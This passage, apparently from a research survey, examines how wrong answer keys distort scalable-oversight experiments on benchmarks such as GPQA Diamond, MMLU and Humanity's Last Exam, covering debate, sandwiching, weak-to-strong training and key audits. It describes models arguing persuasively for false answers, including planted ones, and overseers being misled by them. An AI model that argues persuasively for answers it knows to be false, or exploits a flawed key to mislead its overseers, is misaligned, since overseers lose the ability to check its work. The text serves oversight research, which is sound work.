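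These last two studies compare models with each other, and both rely on a key to decide what counts as an error, so some of the shared "errors" may be shared correct answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of the seven, either the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Such cases are rare, though. The key is correct on most of the 160 questions that all 37 models missed.

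Agreement among models is weaker evidence on GPQA. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, found two Diamond questions on which all seven of their models chose the same option against the key. They checked one of these by hand and found independent support for the key being wrong. They also checked two other suspicious questions by hand and found no such support, though one was ambiguous and the other had a duplicated option. They warn that models may share a gap in knowledge or misread a question in the same way.

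When a model reproduces an error in the answer key, the kind of error offers some clue to the cause. Memorisation is the likelier explanation for an arbitrary slip, such as a key that lists the wrong letter, while a plausible mistake that the model can argue for looks more like a misconception. The misconception may be worse for an oversight experiment, because the overseer then faces a coherent argument for a false answer that is correct according to the researchers' own key.

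### Scoring an overseer against a wrong key

When the key is wrong and the model is right, an overseer who rightly trusts the model loses a point, while one who accepts the key's answer because of a bad argument gets credit for correcting the model. When the model repeats the key's mistake, an overseer who accepts the false answer gains a point, and one who catches the mistake appears to have changed a right answer to a wrong one.

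Suppose the model disagrees with the key on eight Diamond questions and is right on four of them. The key is right on all the other questions. A perfect overseer corrects the model's four real mistakes, leaves everything else alone, and scores 194 out of 198 against the key. The researchers would report that this overseer corrected half of the model's errors. Overseers who chose at random between the model's answer and the key's on those eight questions would get the same result on average.

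Suppose 16 answers in the key are wrong and the model gives the same wrong answer on eight of them. A perfect overseer then scores 182 out of 198, or 92%, while copying the model's answers scores 96%. The researchers would conclude that the oversight method does harm, and they could not detect the mistake from their own data.

Debate experiments use the key to assign sides before any scoring takes place. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated QuALITY questions before a judge who had not read the story, and one debater always defended the stored answer. Judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% when they heard a single adviser. If the key is wrong, the debater the researchers call honest is defending a false answer. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the stored answer, minus a small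 penalty for each extra round. A judge who put 90% on the true answer after one extra round would score −0.2 if the key was right and −3.4 if it was wrong. All participants also saw the stored answer after each debate, so judges would learn from a wrong key to distrust a good argument.

Wrong keys would also affect the explanation of judges' mistakes. Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of these mistakes in debates to the honest debater missing an important argument or piece of evidence, and expected better debaters to miss fewer. If the key is wrong, there is no good argument for the stored answer, so a judge's "mistake" would be hard to distinguish from one caused by a weak debater. Such cases were probably rare here, because the researchers used only questions on which every annotator who had unlimited time with the story chose the stored answer.

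Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models as judges and fixed labels instead of experts on nine tasks, including GPQA. For each question, they paired the answer stored as correct with one of the other options, drawn at random. If the stored answer to a four-option question is wrong, there is a one in three chance that the option drawn is the right answer. Otherwise, both debaters defend wrong answers and the judge cannot choose the right one.

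Kenton and colleagues also tested open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer the model would give by itself. Judges were better at rejecting that debater's wrong choices than those of a single adviser who chose which answer to defend. This result depends on the questions the model gets wrong, which are the first to be contaminated by errors in the key. The study used 128 questions per task. A model that differs from the key on 4% of them makes about five "wrong" choices, and two or three errors in the key would be enough for half of those choices to be correct. In 2024, when GPT-4o still missed half of Diamond, a few wrong keys would have made little difference.

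### Whether the key can still rank methods

It can be reasonable to keep using a key that the model may have overtaken, because no individual expert is likely to do better and a stronger model is not an obvious replacement. When Kim and colleagues scored models against another model's answers, models weaker than the judge scored too high because they shared its mistakes, and stronger models scored too low. Pooling many models doesn't solve the problem. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions.

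A faulty key can also rank methods correctly if its errors lower all their scores by about the same amount. Suppose debate judges find the truth as often on wrongly keyed questions as on others, and the labels are reversed in 5% of debates. The accuracies of 84% and 74% from Michael and colleagues would become 80.6% and 71.6%. The gap would shrink from ten points to nine, and the order would stay the same as long as fewer than half the labels were wrong.

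Some evidence from real benchmarks supports this. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and models' scores rose while their rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's posts. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of getting an answer from a model whose reasoning they had cut short. One was 4.1 points better than the other, and 4.4 points better after they removed 140 suspicious questions out of about 2,200.

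Other benchmarks show the opposite. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last before the benchmark was revised and second afterwards. Strong models score close together on school mathematics, which is presumably why a 5% error rate could change one model's rank so much.

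Faults in the key can also account for a large share of the best models' measured errors when scores are far below 100%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audited ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult pictures on which the best model scored only 42.5%. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of the measured errors fell on images that a relabelling project or a pair of judges had flagged as mislabelled. The share of a model's measured errors that comes from the key depends on how the key's error rate compares with the share of questions the model still misses.

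Oversight experiments allow a rough estimate of how many wrong keys it would take to explain one method's lead over another. At worst, a wrongly keyed question takes a point from the method with the true answer and gives one to the method with the false answer, which shifts the difference between them by two questions. Wrong keys therefore cannot fully explain a lead of more than 2e, twice the key's error rate. In the 2022 MMLU experiment, the assisted overseers' vote was 12.4 percentage points above the model's best score, so wrong keys could not have produced that lead unless more than 6% of them were wrong.

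If a model scores 96%, an overseer can lead it by at most four points. If 2% or more of the keys are wrong, no result can rule out that the lead comes from those errors. If more than 4% are wrong, even a perfect overseer scores lower than someone who copies the model. The table gives these limits for other model scores, and its last column shows the lead a perfect overseer would appear to have if 3% of the keys were wrong.

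| Model's measured score, % | Key error rate below which a lead over copying can be conclusive, % | Key error rate above which a perfect overseer scores below copying, % | Perfect overseer's measured lead at a 3% error rate, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 47 |
| 75 | 12.5 | 25 | 22 |
| 90 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 96 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The 2e rule describes the worst case, in which overseers choose the stored answer on every wrongly keyed question while the model gets all of them right. Overseers won't do that every time, so a smaller lead may still be genuine. But the worst case is plausible when the wrong key is a popular mistake, because people with some training in the subject will be drawn to it. A method that encourages them to follow their first instinct will then score better than one that helps them recognize the mistake.

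So a key with 5% of its answers wrong is still a good standard for a model that scores 75%. For a model that scores 96%, researchers cannot use the same key to tell which methods are better than copying the model's answers, and it may rank the best method last. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls GPQA "clearly saturated", but a dataset can become useless for oversight research somewhat before scores saturate, depending on the key's error rate, which researchers seldom know.

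Guesses about a key's error rate can be far off. When Epoch AI published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be conservative. A much later audit found errors in 42%. On Diamond, Land and Bikel's screen flagged 6 of the 165 questions they used, or 3.6%. If all six keys were wrong and the model scored 96%, a perfect overseer would still score higher than one who copied the model, but no measured lead would be conclusive. Some of the six may be sound questions that are merely hard. Land and Bikel did not try to settle which, because judging GPQA answers takes specialists. The screen also can't flag a wrong key when the strongest models give the same wrong answer, so the true rate could be higher.

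## Auditing and correcting an expert answer key

To find out how many of a key's answers are wrong, researchers have to audit it by having people work out some of the answers again. Auditors of one well-known exam have reported error rates from 15% to 29%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted as an error, so an audit's result is hard to interpret without knowing its procedure.

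### The procedure

An audit has five steps.

1. Choose the questions. Draw a random sample, and add the questions that look suspicious, such as those on which strong models reject the stored answer.
2. Have at least two specialists answer each question without seeing the key, the model's answer or each other's work.
3. Search the literature for evidence for and against the stored answer.
4. Put the objections to the question's writer, then decide which answer is right. This is adjudication.
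5. Correct the question or its key, remove it, or label it unsettled.

The random sample lets specialists estimate the error rate of the whole answer key. Suppose models dispute 40 of 1,000 questions and specialists find that 30 of those keys are wrong. The specialists then review 200 of the other 960 at random and find two more wrong keys. That implies about ten wrong keys among the 960, so roughly 40 in the whole set, or 4%. If they had reviewed only the disputed questions, they would have reported 3% and had no estimate of how many errors they had missed.

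Checking a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty about an answer key's error rate. To be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the answers are wrong, researchers need to check about 150 random questions and find no errors. If they check 300 and find nine errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 1.4% to 5.6%. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so it is simpler to review them all.

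Manually auditing a larger set takes much more work. Truong and colleagues give the example of MMLU, which has some 14,000 questions. If two specialists each spent half an hour on every question, the audit would take 14,000 hours in total, or about seven years of full-time work. Some errors take much less work to find. *Are We Done with MMLU?* found questions where the original exam gives B as the answer and MMLU stores C, which anyone with the source can spot. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) compared the keys of Taiwanese exam questions that were reused in later years and found that they agreed 99.91% of the time. The error rate is therefore at least about one in a thousand, since the comparison can't detect a mistake that the examiners repeated.

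Specialists who answer a question before seeing the stored answer can't be swayed by it, but they will often disagree with it when it is correct. GPQA's validators matched the key on 65% of questions, so one such specialist per question would dispute about a third of the set. The specialist should therefore see the stored answer and the writer's explanation afterwards, and say whether the explanation is convincing. This check will still miss any mistake that the specialist and the writer share.

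An AI agent can do most of a literature search, which leaves less work for experts. The search can catch mistakes that specialists make out of habit, but it can't confirm an answer that nobody has published, and a paper that contradicts the key may itself be wrong.

The adjudication rule can matter more than the quality of the reviewers. Suppose 10% of the keys are wrong, and each of three reviewers independently rejects 70% of the wrong keys and 10% of the right ones. If one rejection is enough to count a key as wrong, the audit will report an error rate of 34%. If two are required, it will report 10%. The second figure is about right, but only because the majority misses about as many wrong keys as it rejects right ones. Asking the writer to reply takes more time and brings in knowledge the reviewers lack, but it also gives the last word to someone with an interest in the answer.

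Removing a doubtful question takes less work than repairing it, but it can ruin an oversight experiment. If researchers drop all eight Diamond questions on which a model that scores 96% disagrees with the key, overseers can score 100% by copying the model and have nothing left to correct.

### Three audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025. Its reviewers did not have to check the full explanation of an answer if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

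HLE also accepted only questions that leading models had failed. This filter raises the share of wrong keys, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the models. If 3.3% of the attempts had a wrong key and all of those got through, about 18% of the surviving questions had a wrong key before human review.

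In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using its agent Crow and independent experts. It concluded that peer-reviewed work directly contradicted 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 points. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes the audit and gives the full breakdown as about 30% contradicted, 50% supported and 20% dependent on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the 29% more loosely as "incorrect or misleading".

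Two of FutureHouse's examples show how much the strength of such evidence varies. One question asks how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment, and the key's answer is one hour. FutureHouse read the US pharmaceutical standard, which anyone can check, as applying that limit only to vials and requiring immediate use of ampoules. An independent expert agreed. According to another key, adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been seen feeding on nectar. FutureHouse found records of them or their relatives eating aphids and sometimes pollen, but no good source for nectar. This makes the key doubtful but doesn't prove it wrong, because a single observation in an obscure paper would be enough to support it.

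Phan and colleagues ran their own audits. Before release, experts from US research universities reviewed 300 questions, and the question writers could reply to any objection. The team then removed or revised the kinds of questions that had caused trouble, such as open-ended ones and those that depended on rounded numbers, and audited another 300. Their final estimate was that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. If that figure rests on the second 300 alone, the sampling error is about four percentage points either way.

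After FutureHouse published its audit, the developers reviewed a subset of the questions in biology, chemistry and health, and experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when the developers counted every question that at least one expert objected to, a rule they say is close to the one FutureHouse used.

The largest revision, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came from Alibaba's Qwen team and covered all 2,500 questions in two stages. Experts first judged each problem and answer, and several strong models attempted it eight times to show where people and models disagreed. A question passed only if the experts affirmatively judged it sound, and 668 passed. For the rest, two independent teams proposed repairs and a third group of experts chose between them or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. Nobody could settle whether the remaining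 689 were valid, so they were placed in a separate category.

Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so they don't mean that 46% of the keys were wrong. Zhai and colleagues' results allow an estimate of how many revisions did affect scores. Correcting the exam raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 7.78 points overall and by 29.94 points on the text-only questions whose problem or answer changed. If the whole gain came from those questions, they make up 7.78 / 29.94 = 26% of the text-only exam. The same calculation gives about 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the other two.

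| Auditor | Questions | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published work directly contradicts the answer | 29% |
| HLE's developers | Sample of the public set | Experts disagree after the writer's reply | 15.4% |
| HLE's developers | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree after review | about 18% |
| HLE's developers | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert objects | 25% |
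| Alibaba | All text-only questions | The problem or answer needed a change | about 26% (calculated) |
| Alibaba | All questions | Nobody could settle whether it was sound | 27.6% |

### Why the estimates differ

The difference in subjects explains a few percentage points of the gap between the two estimates. The exam's developers found more disagreement in biology, chemistry and health than in the exam as a whole, and FutureHouse looked only at chemistry and biology. The rule for counting objections explains more of the gap. The developers' figure rises from 18% to 25%, just below the bottom of FutureHouse's interval, when it counts any single reviewer's objection instead of only the errors reviewers agreed on.

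The remaining dispute is about what makes an answer wrong. Phan and colleagues say that HLE deliberately includes knowledge from contributors' own experiments, which a literature search can't confirm. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option listed, so a reviewer looking for a perfect answer will object to a key that is only the best available. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that settled the matter and that the others had missed. These are good reasons to use several reviewers, but they are a weaker defence of the keys, because an answer that experts can confirm only with its writer's help is a poor standard for marking anyone else. Both sides also had a stake in the outcome, since the developers were defending their own exam and FutureHouse was using its own product to test it.

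Zhai and colleagues counted the most defects because they asked for positive evidence that a question was sound. Their total also includes presentation faults. In computer science, 95% of the defects in problem statements were notation or terminology errors. Most defective answers were simply wrong, from 71% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the experts could not reach a verdict on most of the answers that did not pass the first stage.

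Even the lowest estimate of HLE's key error rate is high for an oversight experiment. An oversight method's lead over simply copying the model's answers can be conclusive only if it is more than twice the key error rate. Since that lead can't exceed the gap between the model's score and 100%, the model must score below about 69% if 15.4% of the keys are wrong, or below 42% if 29% are.

### When every model rejects the key

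Auditors can use models to find the questions worth reviewing. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this on MMLU, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, and it differed from the key. Reviewers settled 63 of these cases and found the key wrong in all of them.

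One question is about how US net exports and GDP change when Americans import an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall. The models all answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because the purchase raises domestic spending by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

The models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the 63 cases. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a third answer for the other. So even here, adopting the models' answers without review would have put two wrong answers in the key.

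The signal also missed most of the errors. Experts had already corrected 85 of the keys in MMLU-Redux, the revised version of the set that *Are We Done with MMLU?* introduced. The 12 models had unanimously rejected the original key in only 34 of these cases. The other 51 errors, or 60%, went unflagged because a single model that gives the keyed answer breaks unanimity. Newer models may have been trained on the corrections, which came out in 2024, and so may have rejected some of the 34 from memory. Memory of those corrections can't explain the 29 errors that Yue and Vance added.

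Two incomplete searches are enough for a rough estimate of the total number of wrong keys. If the models caught 40% of all wrong keys, the same share they caught of the 85, then their 63 confirmed catches imply a total of about 158, or 2.9% of the set. This assumes that the experts and the models searched the same questions, and that the errors one group found were no easier than average for the other to find. Some errors are probably easy for both to see, which would make the true number higher.

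Whether unanimity is as reliable elsewhere depends on how often models unite behind a wrong answer. Let e be the key error rate, s the chance that all the models agree on another answer when the key is wrong, and r the chance that they do so when the key is right. The share of unanimous objections that are justified is

es / (es + (1 − e)r)

On MMLU, about 40% of the key's wrong answers draw a unanimous objection (s). Only about 0.1% of its correct answers do (r), even if the key was right in all six unsettled cases. If 3% of the key's answers are wrong (e), more than 90% of unanimous objections would be justified. If r rose to 5% on a harder set, with s and e unchanged, only 20% would be.

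Weaker models on harder questions seem to come closer to the second case. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each of many medical questions. On three sets, all eight agreed in the first round on 55% to 59% of questions, and 13.4%, 17.7% and 22.3% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a specialist set, the candidates were unanimous less often, and 79% of their unanimous answers were wrong. All eight candidates appear to use the same underlying model at any one time, so they are probably less likely to disagree than 12 models from three companies.

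But "wrong" here means different from the key, and the key may itself contain errors. For key errors to explain the whole result, the keys would have to be wrong on about 8%, 10% and 12% of all the questions in the first three sets and on 23% of MedXpertQA. Given the audits of HLE, all of these rates are conceivable, though it would be surprising if models never shared a medical mistake. The real number of shared errors is lower than reported.

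*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) separates the two kinds of error because it includes an audit of the labels. It started from image questions that a vision-language model had apparently got wrong. Three other models acted as judges, answering the questions without seeing the stored labels or the first model's answers. Among 100 audited items, 37 had a wrong label, and the judges let only one of those through. They caught a much larger share of the errors than the models on MMLU did, partly because a majority was enough to reject a label. But they also rejected 12 of the 45 items on which the label was right and the first model was wrong. Of the 57 items they set aside because they disagreed with the label, only 35 had a wrong label.

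Those 12 items matter for oversight research because they are genuine mistakes by the model, the kind an overseer has to catch, and the cleaning process removed them. It removed a third of the genuine errors, counting three more that the judges found ambiguous. The questions that remain after such cleaning will tend to be those on which the model's mistakes are obvious to other models.

### Letting models correct their own key

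If a laboratory let its model overwrite the answer key wherever they disagreed, the model would score 100% and the score would be meaningless. Real audits are more careful, but a milder form of this problem arises whenever a model influences the key used to grade it or its successors. Later models then gain points for sharing its misconceptions and lose points for having overcome them.

An audit can badly damage an oversight experiment even when it improves the key. In the earlier example, the model is right on four of its eight disagreements with Diamond's key, so copying it scores 190 out of 198 and a perfect overseer scores 194. Suppose a similar model then audits those eight questions. It corrects all four wrong answers in the key, but it also replaces three of the four right ones with the first model's mistakes. The key now has three errors instead of four, but copying the model scores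 197, higher than the perfect overseer's 195.

One audit of medical questions relied on a model's judgment to find problems in the answer keys. In *From Small to Large* (2026), 12 models answered 3,076 questions from four sets. On 107 questions, all 12 gave answers that the key marked wrong, and on 94 of those at least eight models chose the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, then reviewed the keys of the hardest questions. It judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107, and for 60 of another 445 on which the four leading models disagreed.

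If the model was right every time, its 125 flags would mean that at least 4.1% of the whole set is faulty, since it reviewed fewer than a fifth of the questions. But a flag shouldn't count as a finding until an expert has checked the question. The 65 questions are less risky than the 445, because all 12 models lose the same points on them and their ranking stays the same. On the 445, every change to a key helps some of the leading models and hurts others, so any bias in the auditor would bias the comparison.

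Wang and colleagues checked three GPQA Diamond questions by hand, and only one seemed to have a wrong key. An auditor that reports "wrong, outdated or ambiguous" as a single category would count all three, so its flags don't necessarily mean that the key is wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether model judges favour their own output or that of related models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested 50 published claims on 20 models. Only three effects had grown stronger, including the preference of model judges for their own output. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) had three models from two companies mark the same answers to human-written puzzles and found that none favoured its own family by as much as one point. The results probably differ because the puzzle judges compared each answer with a reference they could trust, which leaves little room for preference. A model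 auditing an answer key has no such reference, because it is checking the key itself.

*HLE-Verified* is the hardest case to assess. Its procedure gave one model the stored answer and earlier model responses and asked it for the correct answer. Another model chose among the candidate repairs or rejected them all. Zhai and colleagues say that these outputs were only supporting evidence, that agreement among models is not proof, and that experts made the final decisions. The procedure does not seem to have favored their own company's model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which gained 8.2 points on the full exam, while the seven models' gains ranged from 7.8 to 11.5.

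That comparison would not reveal errors that all the models share, though. After the repairs, GPT-5.2 scored 52% on the changed questions but only about 40% on the rest of the exam, estimated from its overall score. For Grok 4.1, the scores were 43% and about 24%. The repaired questions were now easier for both models than the rest. HLE's filter could have caused this, since an easy question could get into the exam if its key was wrong, but so could repairs that drifted towards the answers models already gave. The unsettled questions also lower the score on the rest, because some of their keys are presumably wrong.

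An audit that reviews only the answers marked wrong can only raise a model's score, because it misses the questions where the model matched a wrong key. Suppose a model scores 93% on 1,000 questions, 27 of its misses are due to wrong keys, and it matches another 20 wrong keys. Reviewing the misses raises its score to 95.7%, but its true accuracy is 93.7%. In one audit of this kind, researchers at Yale University and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers marked wrong on six physics tests and found only 12 genuine physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). One model's score on a test called CritPt rose from around 32% to 94.4%, but the two figures aren't comparable because the second covers only the 54 problems the researchers kept, and the model had four tries at each.

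The remedy is to review a random sample of the questions where the model's answer matches the key, as carefully as those where it doesn't. This takes more work than any other safeguard, because most of the reviews will confirm that the key was right.

Models should pick out questions for people to review and decide. The model may know more than the expert reviewing a question, and it can argue well for its answer. This makes the expert an overseer, and she may be as easily persuaded as the people in *Confirmation bias*, who grew more confident in wrong answers as they researched them. It helps to show her the key's answer and the model's without saying which is which, and to have her write down her own view before she reads an argument for either.

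Researchers can also measure how well this works by planting questions whose keys they know are right, each paired with a plausible wrong answer and a model's argument for it. If the experts accept the wrong answer on three out of ten, a similar share of their real concessions to the model may be mistaken. Researchers can also alter a few keys on purpose to see how many errors the experts overlook.

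The counter-evidence test in *Unanimously Wrong* can help decide which disputes to review first. The test gives models retrieved evidence against their answer and asks them the question again. The models changed 14% to 26.5% of the unanimous answers that were wrong according to the key, and 3.3% to 5.5% of those that were right. Only telling them to argue the other side changed none of 746 answers. Most of the wrong answers did not change even with the evidence, and because right answers were far more common to begin with, an answer that did change was about as likely to have been right as wrong.

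Researchers should fix the rules for changing a key before they see how a change affects their results. They should then report results with the original key, with the corrected key, and without the unsettled questions. If an oversight method beats copying the model in only one of these three versions, the result depends on the adjudication. A model that scores 96% on GPQA Diamond leaves eight disputes to adjudicate. If researchers add eight planted questions and three specialists spend an hour on each question, the work takes 48 hours of specialists' time. The main difficulty is finding three people in the right specialism who can tell when the model is wrong.

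## Restoring the order with a weaker model or a less informed overseer

Correcting the answer key makes the scoring fairer, but a model that scores 96% on GPQA Diamond still scores far above the specialists. The cheapest way to restore the order U < M < E is to keep the questions and change the model or the overseer. Researchers can use an older or deliberately limited model as M, use a weak model as the overseer, or withhold from the overseer information the experts have.

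### Overseeing a weaker model

GPT-4o still scores between non-experts and experts on GPQA Diamond, and it misses about half of the questions, so overseers have many errors to correct. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue that a question set on which the best models have reached the ceiling can still show whether a method helps weak judges evaluate a moderately capable model. But they add that a method tested on a set no model has mastered is more likely to carry over to future models.

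The drawback of a weaker model is that it usually fails because it doesn't know the answer, and questioning GPT-4o can't elicit chemistry it never learned. A weaker model's mistakes may also be easier to catch. Many of the people who corrected GPT-3.5 in *Confirmation bias* did so because it contradicted itself. A method that relies on contradictions could seem effective with that model but fail with one that argues consistently for a false answer.

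A deliberately limited model avoids the first problem because it still has the knowledge. A commenter on Sam Bowman's *Artificial Sandwiching* (2022), a post about running these experiments without human participants, gave a chess example. A strong chess program serves as the expert. The assistant is a copy of that program, altered to sometimes recommend a random move or a move from a program trained to lose in ways a weak player wouldn't notice. A weaker program plays against itself, with the option of getting advice from the assistant, and learns from the resulting games. The experiment succeeds if the weaker program reaches the expert's level without any information about how the assistant was altered.

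Random mistakes make this too easy. If an assistant answers a two-option question wrong a quarter of the time, at random, an overseer who asks nine times and takes the majority answer is wrong only about 5% of the time, without understanding anything. The commenter conceded that he had more or less reduced the problem to learning from a noisy signal, and Bowman was unsure whether that has much to do with alignment.

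Consistent mistakes are a better test. Suppose a model agrees with Diamond's key on 190 questions, and researchers instruct it to argue for a wrong option on 70 of them, always the same option for a given question. Its score falls to 61%. The unrestricted model can serve as the expert, since its answers to those 70 questions match the key. The researchers planted 70 of the 78 answers that count as wrong, so errors in the key can account for only a few.

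Planted mistakes are probably still easier to catch than a model's own. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse against advisers arguing for wrong answers they had chosen themselves than against advisers assigned a wrong answer. This is probably because models choose wrong answers on hard questions, while researchers assign them regardless of difficulty. Companies also train their models to be honest, which may make them poor advocates for answers they would not have given. An experiment with planted mistakes therefore measures how well overseers catch a model arguing for an answer it was assigned, on questions of average difficulty. Planting more of the mistakes on hard questions would make the difficulty more realistic.

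### Weak models as overseers

Another option is to lower U by replacing the human overseer with a weak model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) did this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small language model on correct labels for a task, then had it label new examples. They trained a much larger model on only those labels, including the mistakes, and measured whether it did better than the small model. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score, which they call the ceiling, represents everything the large model can do on the task.

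Their measure of success has the same formula as gap recovered, with the small model's score as U and the ceiling as E. Using the ceiling avoids one problem with human experts, because a model cannot exceed its own ceiling. Their method also comes closer to Cotra's proposal than the 2022 experiment did, since the overseer's judgements train the model. The researchers still need correct labels to set the ceiling and mark the result, so errors in the labels would distort both.

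On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the student recovered about 25%. This rose to nearly 80% when training also rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher's. On reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of several ChatGPT responses people prefer, the student usually recovered only about 10%. This is discouraging because reward modelling is the task closest to how companies now supervise their models.

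The students also learned some of their teachers' mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have added 15 percentage points to the share recovered, but finding that moment takes correct labels, which a real overseer does not have. Burns and colleagues call this cheating and do not count it as a method. However, they checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, but held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly proves that the student's performance is limited mainly by the teacher's quality and by training too long on the teacher's labels.

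These results may be too optimistic about human supervision for two reasons. First, a future model trained on human writing will be very good at predicting what people would say, so it could learn to reproduce its supervisors' mistakes instead of using its own knowledge. GPT-4 has no particular practice at predicting what a small model would say. Second, GPT-4's training text contained human answers to many similar tasks, so the weak labels drew out an ability that people had already demonstrated in that text. Knowledge that no one has written down may be harder to draw out.

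In other experiments the weak model only judges. Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue both sides of a question before judges of different strengths. On questions where the judge and debaters had the same information, such as those from MMLU and GPQA, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better answering alone than after a debate. GPT-3.5 did better after a debate (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse after a debate. Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. So even when U is well below M, the overseer has to be good enough to use the help.

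The deference baseline applies here too. When Gemini 1.5 Pro chose between two answers itself, it was right on 84% of these questions. When a single adviser argued for the answer it had chosen, judges found the adviser about equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. Training a model on such judgements would reinforce its mistakes along with its correct answers.

Weak models may also be poor substitutes for people. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges scored 12 to 24 points higher than model judges in every comparison. Kenton and colleagues suspect this weakness comes partly from training, since companies teach models to answer questions but rarely to judge an argument between two others. When they asked model judges to reason step by step first, accuracy tended to fall or stay the same, perhaps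 because the judges relied on their own reasoning and ignored the better reasoning they were given.

### Judging by expert-annotated errors

A judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing. *FindTheFlaws* offers a stricter test, with five sets of long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics and science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. Experts marked which solutions are flawed and, in most cases, located or described the error. An overseer can therefore be scored on both whether it rejects a flawed solution and whether it does so for the right reason.

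One of the sets reuses GPQA Diamond. GPT-4 drafted a wrong solution for each question, with the first error marked, and specialists rewrote or modified 165 of the 198 drafts. Recchia and colleagues asked for errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had time to search the web. They set aside seven questions because the specialists disagreed with the original writers. Those seven are 3.5% of Diamond, almost the same share that Land and Bikel's screen flagged, but the two groups may not contain the same questions, and the answer keys may be correct.

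Recchia and colleagues tested five models that were current in early 2025. On the Diamond solutions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at naming the error. On several of the tasks, the open model Llama 3.3 70B was the weakest, at least one other model was clearly better, and the human experts or the best model were better still. An old question set can therefore still provide all three levels of a sandwich, with Llama as the overseer.

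Human experts did best relative to the models on Lojban, where one expert judged 92% of sentences correctly and named the error in 87% of the flawed ones. All five models fell well short of both figures. On the medical set, single clinicians judged only 58% of solutions correctly and named 34% of the errors, and almost every model beat them. This is partly because the researchers chose questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong and kept those on which at least one of two clinicians agreed with the published answer.

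These comparisons need repeating before anyone relies on them, because today's models are far stronger than the five in the study. A sandwich with Llama at the bottom will hold for longer than the claim that Lojban experts outperform models, because fixed models fill its two lower positions. The marking may also be biased, since another language model decided whether the judge's description of an error matched the expert's and may have favoured some ways of describing errors over others.

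### Hiding the text from the overseer

Khan and colleagues created the gap between overseer and expert by withholding the source text from the judge. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge saw only the question, the arguments and any quotations, which a tool checked against the story. The questions came from the hard part of QuALITY, reduced to two answer options each. In the comparison condition, the judge could question a single adviser that argued for an assigned answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

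| | Language-model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| No story, no help | 48 | 60 |
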